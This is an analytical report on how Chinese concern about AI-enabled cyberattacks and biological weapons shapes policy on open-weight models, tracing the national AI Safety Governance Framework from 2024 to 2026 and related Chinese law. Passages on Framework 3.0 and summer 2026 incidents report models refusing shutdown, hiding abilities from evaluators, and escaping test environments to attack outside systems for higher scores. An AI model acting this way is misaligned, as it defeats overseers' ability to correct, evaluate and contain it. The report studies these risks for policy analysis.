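# Chinese concern over AI cyber and biological risks, and its effect on policy towards open models

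## Open models, the two risks, and who makes AI policy in China

China is the main source of advanced AI models that anyone can download and run. The best known are Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and the models of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models this way in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to an industry ministry figure in People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Chinese officials increasingly warn that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and open models are hard to keep from people who would misuse them. Whether that worry has changed what Beijing lets its laboratories publish is a separate question, because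 governments restrict technology for many reasons and tend to announce the one that is easiest to defend.

### What publishing the weights does

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of a leading model spends hundreds of millions of dollars to produce these numbers. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples.

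Developers choose how much of a model to release. A closed model stays on the provider's servers, and the public uses it through a website, an app or an API, a connection through which other software sends it requests. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights on a public site such as Hugging Face. Few developers also release the training data and code, so the usual Chinese term, "open source", overstates what most releases include. People's Daily acknowledges that in AI the term mainly means open weights. Even with only the weights, a hospital can use a model while keeping patient records on its own machines, a small country can adapt one to its language without paying to train its own, and outside researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed.

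Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open weights have "no undo button". Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which will stop many casual users, but copies on other servers and private disks survive. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

Developers also lose the ability to monitor how a model is used once they release its weights. A company that runs a closed model can screen requests for attempts to write malware and suspend the accounts behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes experimental malware found by security researchers that contacts an AI service while it runs and obtains new code to evade antivirus software. The provider can cut off the supply of code by closing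 the attacker's account, but not if the attacker runs downloaded weights on a private server.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo those refusals because they depend on the same numbers as everything else the model does. Özcan and colleagues say this takes minimal cost and effort, and that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for harmless purposes. Licences do not help much. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway. A more promising defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this can work ten times better against malicious fine-tuning than protections added afterwards, though it may also deprive the model of some useful knowledge.

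A model's size partly limits who can run it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists Kimi K3 among four Chinese models with at least two trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model that large takes up at least a terabyte, far more than an ordinary computer can run at useful speed. But users can rent more powerful hardware, and the model's developer can't control who does.

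Not every open release is dangerous. Specialists look at marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. A weak model adds almost nothing, but the marginal risk of a strong one is hard to estimate. Small increases in risk, each acceptable at the time, can also add up to a large one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for developers to test worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm.

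### Two routes to harm

A cyberattacker picks a target, finds a weakness in its software, writes code to exploit that weakness, and then keeps access long enough to steal data or wreck something. Models can already help with the middle steps. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, plus some they hadn't planted. Models can also write malicious code, disguise it and adapt it to a particular target.

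Evidence about models acting on their own has changed quickly. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people involved only at critical decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still contained no real-world case of an AI system carrying out an attack from start to finish; models lost track of what they were doing over long sequences of steps. That assessment was out of date by the summer, when the US developers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their models evaded security controls and attacked third-party websites, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. On Chinese open models, the same article cites researchers at the US security company CrowdStrike, who said in October 2026 that hackers had used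 DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

Biological weapons pose a different problem, because a would-be attacker needs equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill as well as knowledge. A general-purpose model can supply some of the guidance that a novice would otherwise need from an experienced colleague. In one study, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

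Researchers mostly design new biological material with specialist software trained on biological data, rather than with chatbots. They have used one such model to generate a heavily modified virus, although it infects bacteria, not people. Most of these tools are open-weight, and a survey of 375 found that only 3% had any safeguards. A rule about chatbots would mostly not cover these tools. It would affect biological design only indirectly, because general-purpose AI agents can now operate the tools for people who could not use them unaided.

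Cyber risk is much easier to observe than biological risk. Researchers can test a model on a practice network and count the systems it breaks into, and real attacks leave traces that security companies investigate and report on. Causes are still hard to identify, since a rise in recorded attacks may reflect AI or just better detection.

There is very little direct evidence about biological risk. Testing whether a chatbot helps a novice build a weapon could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing the result could help someone else build one. Researchers instead test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and governments classify much of the relevant data. Early trials found that chatbots offered little or no advantage over an internet search, but a later trial of models without safeguards found a substantial one. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's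 chief AI scientist, expected the biological danger to follow the cyber one. In Hong Kong in November 2026, he spoke of models' cyber ability, "and soon the bio ability", becoming great enough to do harm. Governments have to act on forecasts of biological risk, whereas they can already point to hacking incidents.

### *Anquan*, and its partner

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. English-speaking specialists usually separate them. In *State of AI Safety in China*, by Concordia AI (安远AI), AI safety concerns broad harm from AI systems, through accidents or misuse, while AI security concerns attacks on the systems themselves. The report translates *anquan* as "safety/security" where the Chinese is ambiguous.

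Officials use *anquan* even more broadly. "Content security" in Chinese regulation means controlling politically unwelcome material, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The list of security fields has also grown since Xi Jinping introduced his "holistic national security concept" in 2014. It now includes technology, data, food, energy and biology, according to China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*. Xi also tied the protection of intellectual property to national security in a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk. So a Chinese rule that invokes *anquan* may be about hackers, censorship or trade secrets.

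Officials routinely pair security with development (*fazhan*). A 2022 party manual likens the two to "two wings in flight or the two wheels that move a cart", as translated in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Chapter Five Uphold the Integrated Planning of Development and Security*. The party leadership has since made coordinating them a principle of the five-year plan for 2026–2030, as a Chinese article translated in Sinocism's *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* explains. The pairing entered AI policy early. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, the first edition of a non-binding national guide to AI risks, puts "equal emphasis on development and security" in its opening principle and gives priority to innovation in the next. The formula sets no balance between the two, so a ministry can cite it either to promote open models, which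 have won Chinese companies users and standing abroad, or to restrict them.

### Who does what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. It led the writing of the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and set up the system under which developers register models and test them before launch. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the CAC focused mainly on political content for most of the past five years, and only in the last two or so has it also turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sits under the CAC and writes technical standards for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents TC260's annual updates of the AI Safety Governance Framework as the CAC's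 way of keeping its influence without issuing new binding law.

The Commerce Ministry administers controls on technology exports, including the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on scientific strategy and funds major national projects. In October 2026 it joined the Commerce Ministry in proposing to add AI models to the catalogue. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, coordinates AI policy across the ministries, though Beijing has never announced that role and Sheehan is unsure how well the coordination works. The commission also led the security review that undid Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese origins.

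No Chinese body has clear authority to judge how dangerous a frontier model is, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies this gap, which matters particularly for open models. The CAC developed its regulatory tools for online services and their content, while the Commerce Ministry developed its own for transfers to foreigners, and neither set fits model weights posted on a public website very well. China's earlier AI rules are a further reason for caution about motives. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judged that control of political content had been the core driver of the country's binding AI rules up to then.

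### Judging whether concern drives a policy

Outsiders cannot see into the meetings where Chinese officials decide such things, but they can put four questions to each policy:

- Does the official text name cyber or biological misuse as its reason?
- Would the rule actually stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights?
- Did it follow an event that exposed the risk?
- Does another motive, such as profit, protection of technology or bargaining with Washington, explain it equally well?

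Some of these answers are stronger evidence than others. A stated reason is weak evidence because it is easy to give, especially when *anquan* has such a broad meaning, although drafters commit themselves to more when they mention power stations or pathogens than when they mention security in general. Whether a rule would stop free publication is better evidence, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Even so, a weak rule may reflect sincere worry if officials compromised because they must also serve development. Timing is useful evidence mainly for cyber risk. A rule on biological risk may never follow an incident, so the lack of one is not strong evidence that the rule had another motive.

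The hardest task is separating rival motives for the same policy. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson cited attacks on critical infrastructure when explaining the October 2026 export proposal. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the consultant Ryan Etzcorn stresses instead that the proposal targets industries where China "holds a growing edge". Both may be right, so it is worth looking for details that fit only one of the motives.

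Suppose a ministry orders developers to obtain a licence before they send a model's weights to a foreign customer, and the preamble cites the risk of terrorist cyberattacks on power grids. The order does not cover weights that a developer posts on a public website, and it appears three weeks after a foreign company tried to buy a leading Chinese laboratory. A terrorist could still download the public weights for free. The takeover bid prompted the order, and a wish to keep valuable technology in China explains both the licence requirement and its timing. Concern over misuse may have played a part, but it probably was not the main reason for the rule.

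Now suppose the order also covers public downloads and follows a blackout that investigators traced to a downloaded model. The preamble becomes far more believable, though the order could still be meant to protect technology, since a free download gives the technology away. But protecting technology would no longer explain the rule if the ministry let developers publish the models that proved harmless in a hacking test, however valuable, and held back only the rest.

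## The national AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most complete official Chinese list of AI risks. TC260 published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. All three versions categorise the risks, propose technical and administrative remedies, and advise AI developers and users. Because TC260 revises the same document every year, comparing the versions shows roughly when officials took up each concern. Biological weapons were already in version 1.0, and open models were added in version 2.0.

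### Authorship and legal force

The Framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer, who analysed version 2.0 for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, liken it to the voluntary AI guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. A laboratory that ignored it would face no penalty unless it also broke a Chinese law or regulation. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states a modest aim, to build practical consensus on preventing AI risks.

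The framework's authorship still matters. The CAC guided the drafting, and its subordinate bodies did much of the work. China's computer emergency response centre issued version 2.0 jointly with TC260, and the acknowledgements list leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies behind version 3.0.

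Because the text has so many contributors, it reflects what regulators, scientists and companies were all willing to endorse. It is decent evidence of informed opinion around the CAC, but weaker evidence of what the party leadership thinks. Some contributors also have a stake in the outcome. Alibaba, for example, publishes the Qwen models, so it had good reason to resist wording that would discourage open release, although nobody outside the process knows whether it did.

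The September release dates are little evidence of motive. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that TC260 released the last two versions during the annual national cybersecurity week, most recently at its opening ceremony in Jinan. Version 3.0 appeared shortly before Xi Jinping was scheduled to meet Donald Trump in Washington, but a new version was due that month anyway.

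### Biological weapons were there in 2024

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers weapons under dual-use technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. It states that AI could greatly reduce the ability that non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Western specialists call this uplift. The list matches the English abbreviation CBRN, except that it omits radiological weapons and adds missiles.

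Version 1.0 also proposes remedies:

- Developers should keep sensitive data about these weapons out of the training material.
- Providers should restrict a service to what its users actually need, and cut features that people might abuse.
- Providers should get better at tracing what their systems are finally used for, so as to prevent weapons manufacture.

Version 1.0 of the framework already covered the misuse of CBRN weapons, and version 2.0 discussed it in more depth. Sheehan and Singer count this misuse among the changes that made 2.0 "a significant evolution in risks covered", but the remedy they quote from 2.0, excluding weapons data from training, was already in 1.0 in almost the same words.

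Version 2.0 added an explanation of how the danger arises. According to the passage quoted by China Daily (2025), developers train models on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up documents while answering and passing them to the model. Extremists or terrorists could use the combination to learn about such weapons and even make them, which would undermine existing arms controls. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably take in dual-use knowledge during training. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official expert commentary on 2.0, regarded its treatment of extreme risks as one of the most important updates.

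The fuller explanation also shows why filtering training data may not be enough, since the finished system may retrieve the missing material from elsewhere. Filtering is still the only one of the three remedies that has any effect after a developer publishes the weights, because restricting a service and tracing its use both depend on a provider that can see the users. However, the summary table in 1.0 matches weapons misuse only with those two measures. It lists the exclusion of weapons data under a different risk, improper content in training data. So although TC260 had recognised the biological danger by 2024, the protection it matched to that danger was suited to closed models.

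Version 3.0 gives less prominence to biological risks than to cyber risks. Its preface singles out automated cyberattacks, the spread of digital risks into the physical world, and AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control, but doesn't mention pathogens or weapons of mass destruction. The statement of principles is broader, calling for work on shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks and listing threats to human survival and development among the dangers that need prompt action. Neither point appeared in the principles of version 1.0. OhmyNews says 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks that preoccupy Americans, along with many that don't.

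Other signs suggest that the CAC had not lost interest in biology. Four days before the release, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, led with the news that the regulator had flagged risks where AI and biology meet. The difference in prominence probably has more to do with evidence than interest, because by September 2026 the drafters could point to actual cyber incidents but nothing comparable for biological weapons.

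### Cyberattack grows from one entry to a section

Cyberattack was a fairly minor item in version 1.0, listed fourth among cyberspace risks after harmful content, unlabelled AI output and leaks of confidential information. The entry covered most of the common techniques, including finding and exploiting software flaws, cracking passwords and sending phishing emails, and concluded that AI makes attacks easier to launch and harder to stop. The passage on dual-use technologies also mentioned the use of AI to design cyber weapons that could discover flaws automatically and strike a wide range of targets.

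For the main entry, TC260 proposed a mechanism to stop anyone from interfering or tampering with a model while it runs. This protects the model from hackers but does not protect their victims, because a criminal can get malicious code from a model that is working as designed. The measures for the dual-use passage, limits on features and tracing of end use, fit the risk better, but they again require a provider.

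The main changes that Sheehan and Singer identified in version 2.0 of the framework concerned open models, jobs and other social effects, and catastrophic risks, but not cyberattacks. By 2026, cyberattacks had their own section (2.2.3), with three entries and a box of further explanation.

The entry on the spread of attack capability describes an attacker who types instructions in ordinary language and lets the AI carry out a complex operation. It says attackers could even build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on to others, which would make attacks larger, more persistent and harder to detect. Of the three entries, this one is the most relevant to open models, because no provider is watching an attacker who runs a downloaded model. The entry is about AI in general, though, and does not make that connection.

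Section 2.2.3 then says that conventional security products depend on fixed rules and samples of earlier attacks, so an attack that changes its methods while under way can get past them. It describes a risk of structural failure and adds that uneven AI development upsets the balance of capabilities in cyberspace, without saying between whom. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, was more explicit in September 2026, when he named two American systems, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as potentially serious threats to critical infrastructure in China, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Neither system's weights are public, so stopping Chinese laboratories from publishing their own weights would do nothing about these systems, and it might deprive Chinese defenders of useful tools. Someone very worried about AI-enabled hacking could therefore still favour open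 release.

The last entry concerns attacks that no human ordered. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks in several steps, may break the rules while pursuing a legitimate goal, form the intention to attack and carry out the attack. In serious cases, this could cause a large cyber incident without warning. According to the box, this could happen because models have become much better at coding and long-term planning, and people now let agents use networks, run programs and handle files. If the limits on the model's behaviour, its isolation from other systems and the monitoring are all inadequate, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real actions.

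A separate box on unexpected behaviour by models reports that some refused to shut down, others hid their abilities from evaluators, and others broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to raise their scores. The last description closely resembles the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems.

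The cyber section is up to date, covering incidents from only weeks before. But those incidents involved closed American models, and the natural response to them is to control what agents may do. OhmyNews reports that, under an appendix on agents in version 3.0, operators should give each agent an identity and as few permissions as possible, require human approval for high-risk operations, and withdraw the agent's credentials when they retire it. These precautions make sense whether the agent uses an open or a closed model.

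### What the three versions say about open models

Version 1.0 has no entry on the misuse of open models. The closest entry warns that flaws in a foundation model pass into the models that others build from it. The document treats outsiders obtaining a model's parameters as theft, and the harms it lists are mainly to the owner: infringed intellectual property, leaked business secrets and a model that no longer works reliably.

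Elsewhere, version 1.0 recommends openness. Under supply chain security, TC260 calls for making AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms" and for building an open ecosystem. The summary table lists this measure as a response to the risk that foreign governments will cut off China's access to chips, software and tools. In 2024, then, the Framework treated open source as a security measure. This may be the clearest evidence that the word *anquan* is a poor guide to whether a policy will favour or restrict openness.

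By 2025 Chinese developers were releasing open models in quick succession, and TC260 had to address them. Sheehan and Singer regard Framework 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warns that defects in an open base model can spread and grow as people adapt it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The only technical remedy it offers is for developers and others to better assess how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. Their criticism seems fair, because better assessment might catch a flaw that a hospital would otherwise inherit by accident, but it would not stop a criminal from retraining a model on purpose.

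Version 3.0 comes much closer to the real problem in clause 2.1.1(b), on unreliable safety mechanisms. The clause says that inadequate training can leave any model without a proper grasp of safety rules. It criticises closed models because the developer designs the safeguards alone, the rules are opaque and difficult for outsiders to audit, users cannot adjust them, and the safeguards are poor at distinguishing between situations. It criticises open models because users may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

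The criticism of open models is accurate and specific. It identifies two features that distinguish published weights from a hosted service: users can remove the safeguards, and the weights cannot be recalled. Someone justifying the decision to hold back a dangerous model could quote this clause, while a defender of open release could quote the sentence before it, because outsiders can inspect downloaded weights far more easily than a model that stays on a company's servers. The framework does not say which set of faults is worse. This even-handedness is also convenient for China, because the best-known closed models are American and the best-known open ones are Chinese.

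Version 3.0 also places the clause on safeguards among the technical defects of models, some distance from the section on cyberattack. The clause and the entry on attack capability don't refer to each other, so a reader has to combine them to reach the argument that matters for policy, which is that an attacker could download a capable model, strip out its refusals and use it to break into computer systems.

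Official commentary on 3.0 has focused on other aspects of open source. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's report on the release, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre identifies gaps in China's compliance testing. He wants regular professional tests for contaminated training data, the strength of safety guardrails, and backdoors in open-source components (hidden access that lets an attacker control software later). Wang is concerned there about Chinese users installing unsafe software, which is a separate problem from criminals in China or abroad misusing software that works.

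CNR's summary of company duties also fits services better than open models. According to the summary, companies should build safety requirements into every stage of a product, from design and development to launch, operation and withdrawal. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the model's operation and withdrawal.

### Grading risks by use

The Framework sorts AI risks by severity, which looks as if it could support restrictions on the most dangerous models. Version 1.0 proposed that the authorities classify AI systems and register those that pass a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, or that operate in particular industries. These systems would need safety protection throughout their working lives. Version 2.0 introduced a rubric for grading risks, which regulators in each sector are meant to adapt to their own field. In version 3.0, the grade depends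 on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. OhmyNews reports that there are five grades and that more detailed rules for each industry will follow.

This grading works well enough for a hospital introducing a diagnostic system, because the hospital knows what the system will do and for how many patients. A laboratory about to publish a model knows how capable the model is, but can only guess where and on what scale others will use it. If the same weights end up in both a homework app and a hacker's toolkit, the two uses get different grades, but the laboratory needs a single grade before it publishes.

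A grading scheme for releases would have to be based mainly on capability, such as how many practice networks a model can break into. TC260's intelligence criterion and the registration threshold in version 1.0 of the framework both leave room for that, but the emphasis so far has been on use. OhmyNews argues that China regulates according to what an AI system does, whereas the American debate centres on how powerful a model is.

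### Illegal content, ideology and foreign supply

The framework covers many risks besides cyberattacks and weapons. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty in version 2.0, including falling demand for labour, the erosion of people's ability to learn independently, and emotional dependence on chatbots. Version 3.0 adds a category for robots and other AI with a physical body, which could injure someone if they misread their surroundings.

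Political control is a concern in every version, although 2.0 and 3.0 list more risks alongside it. Version 1.0 lists harmful content first among the cyberspace risks and describes it as a threat to national and "ideological security". A later entry covers the use of AI for cognitive warfare, or organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. OhmyNews reports that 3.0 includes both, along with risks to cultural diversity and the problem of reconciling AI's energy use with carbon targets. Sheehan and Singer expected content control to remain prominent even as large-scale dangers received more attention.

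Version 3.0 also criticizes the United States without naming it. It lists among AI's inherent safety risks the possibility that certain countries will exploit their technological monopolies and use export controls to block the global supply chain. This clause dates from version 1.0, where it referred to chips, software and tools. By 2026 it also covered services, a sensible addition because Chinese companies could lose access to American models. According to OhmyNews, an appendix includes respect for national sovereignty and the right not to be forced to take sides among the principles of trustworthy AI.

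An official who cites the Framework in support of testing models before release could be aiming at malicious code or at forbidden political opinions. Fear of foreign supply cut-offs, by contrast, is a reason to favour open models, because a company that has downloaded one keeps it whatever a foreign government decides. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over how to frame and prioritise them. A list of risks can hide such differences, since two governments may both include biological weapons even if one would give up far more than the other to prevent their misuse.

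### From the Framework into standards

The Framework is not binding, but its ideas can gain force later, usually through technical standards, some voluntary and some mandatory. When version 1.0 appeared, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, expected new standards to adopt the Framework's basic elements and future AI legislation to draw on it. In January 2025, TC260 published a plan for standards to implement version 1.0. AI Safety in China later reported that a new working group, WG9, was to propose a structured system of AI safety standards, but that TC260 had not yet updated its plan for version 2.0.

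Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told the state broadcaster that trade bodies could bring security companies and their customers together to write group standards, some of which might become industry or national standards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an evaluation system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would.

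Policy on AI agents has moved furthest along this route. In a May 2026 policy, the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry named loss of control during operation as a security risk for agents and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. A major standards body then proposed eight new agent standards in a 90-page report, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Tse believes would be the first in the world.

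The Framework's concern about agents also appears in ministry policy and in a draft standard with legal force. A similar sequence for open weights would start from clause 2.1.1(b) and lead to a standard specifying which abilities developers should test before publication and which results should stop them from publishing. The Framework first listed open models as a hazard in 2025, so the absence of such a standard a year later might mean only that the work takes time. It might also mean that officials agree about agents but not about openness.

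### Concern, and the distance to a policy

The Framework clearly helps China to look responsible abroad, and a sceptic could dismiss the whole exercise as diplomacy. An expert quoted by China Daily presented version 2.0 as a way of "further aligning with international norms". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited version 3.0 the day after it came out, when reporters asked him about American warnings of AI catastrophe. He also called for global governance with the United Nations in the main role, and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

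But diplomacy does not explain much of the detail. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners could have repeated the sentence about weapons from 1.0 every year. Later versions instead explained how weapons knowledge gets into a model, rewrote the cyber section after a summer of incidents, and admitted a defect in open models, the kind China is best known for. Officials also told a domestic audience, in Chinese, about gaps in testing. It is reasonable to conclude that experts close to the CAC take these dangers seriously and have worried about biological misuse since at least 2024.

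Version 3.0 of the framework still makes promoting AI innovation the first priority, as 1.0 did, and its principles do not say how much innovation developers should give up for safety. Even if a future version explicitly advised laboratories not to publish dangerous models, a laboratory that wanted the downloads could ignore the advice unless a regulator adopted it or a binding standard included it.

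Version 1.0 mentions one legal limit on handing over a model, which is that anyone who provides AI models or algorithms to foreigners should comply with export controls. TC260 listed this among its measures on training data, next to a rule about sending data abroad, and did not connect it with weapons or hacking. The Commerce Ministry, not TC260, has the power to decide what the controls cover.

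## What Chinese law already requires on cyber and biological risk

A Chinese company must meet many legal requirements before it can offer a chatbot to the public. Few of them apply if the company only posts the chatbot's weights on a site such as Hugging Face. China's AI rules mostly cover services, its cyber rules cover networks and the products connected to them, and its biological rules cover laboratories and materials. A file of weights does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

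### Generative AI services

The main binding rules on chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC and six other central government agencies issued. Article 2 applies them only to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering such services to the public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) read this as excluding research and internal use. Article 22 treats access through an API as a service, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by supplying its model only to other companies' software.

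The Measures do not mention downloads, and on a plain reading they do not cover uploading a model's weights, because the developer provides no further service. A company in Shanghai that builds a public chatbot on the weights becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties, but the Measures do not apply to a chatbot that a company in São Paulo builds on them for Brazilian customers. A regulator could perhaps argue that an upload to a Chinese website offers a service to the mainland public, but that would stretch the wording.

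Article 14 is the most useful provision against hackers. It requires a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity to take measures such as warning the user, restricting functions or suspending the service, and to keep records and report the matter to the authorities. A developer that has only published a model's weights cannot suspend users in this way, because they have no accounts with it.

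Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which suggests that the drafters were worried about influence on the public. Article 4 lists the content that providers must prevent, starting with subversion of state power and including separatism, the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The list covers instructions for making a weapon only if another law already bans them.

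In February 2024, TC260 issued a technical document that turned these provisions into a practical test. It listed 31 risks in five groups: content contrary to socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses. Companies had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers they sampled had to be acceptable. They also needed a separate set of questions that the model should refuse.

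In a general passage of the document, TC260 told providers to pay attention to the possible use of generative AI to write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons. But neither malware nor weapons was among the 31 risks, and TC260 attached no question bank or pass mark to the advice. It had therefore named the two dangers together seven months before the first version of the Framework, but had left companies to decide what to do about them.

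The testing system can still influence open models indirectly. The 2024 document told companies that build a service on someone else's foundation model to choose one already filed with the regulator, so a laboratory that wants Chinese businesses to adopt its open model has a reason to get it tested and filed. Most large laboratories also run chatbots of their own in China, and the training that prepares a model for the political tests remains in the weights when they publish it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese models come with some political discipline built in, and describes the rules for services hosted in China as unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring. However, a model can pass the political tests and still be very good at breaking into computers.

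### The Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the new AI provision as embedding AI governance in a fundamental national security law. The provision itself is much milder for developers than that description suggests.

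Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law directs the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. Its second paragraph encourages the use of AI to defend networks. The article places no duty on companies that train or publish models, according to the full translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for a clause that would both support innovation and strengthen risk prevention, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). Article 20 does not restrict anyone yet, but regulators could cite it when they write stricter rules.

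The amendment has more immediate consequences for organisations that hackers might attack, because it raises the fines for operators that neglect their defences. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum for critical infrastructure, which includes energy, transport and finance, rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about US$1.43 million) when the failure has especially grave consequences. For other network operators, it rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan. Raising these fines is one way to address fears of AI-enabled hacking without restricting open models, since better-defended networks are harder to attack whatever software the attacker uses.

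The amended law also covers more foreign activity. Chinese authorities could previously pursue foreigners who attacked the country's critical infrastructure and caused grave consequences. They can now hold foreigners liable for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, and may freeze their assets if the consequences are grave. At least on paper, the law would cover a foreign hacker who used a downloaded Chinese model to attack a Chinese company, but it probably would not cover the model's developer.

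Article 29 comes closest to a rule on what people may publish. It bans supplying programs or tools "specifically used" for intrusion, disrupting networks or stealing data, and giving technical support to anyone the supplier knows is doing these things. A general-purpose model has many legitimate uses, so it is hard to call it a tool specifically for intrusion. The ban on support is also hard to apply, because a laboratory that publishes weights does not know who will download them. Someone who retrained those weights into a dedicated hacking model and shared it would have a much weaker defence. As written, the law therefore holds the person who adapts a model for crime responsible, rather than the laboratory that made the original.

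### Reporting software flaws to the state

China regulates knowledge of software flaws more tightly than it regulates the models that can find them. In July 2021 the CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry jointly issued rules on vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. A vulnerability is most useful to an attacker before the software's maker has fixed it. *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评* (段 and 解, 2021) lists three groups with duties under the rules: suppliers of hardware and software, network operators, and people or organisations that find, collect or publish vulnerabilities.

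Suppliers must report a flaw to the industry ministry's platform within two days of discovering it, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The law firm Garrigues says suppliers that fail to fix or report a flaw may be fined up to 500,000 yuan, and that security platforms generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists.

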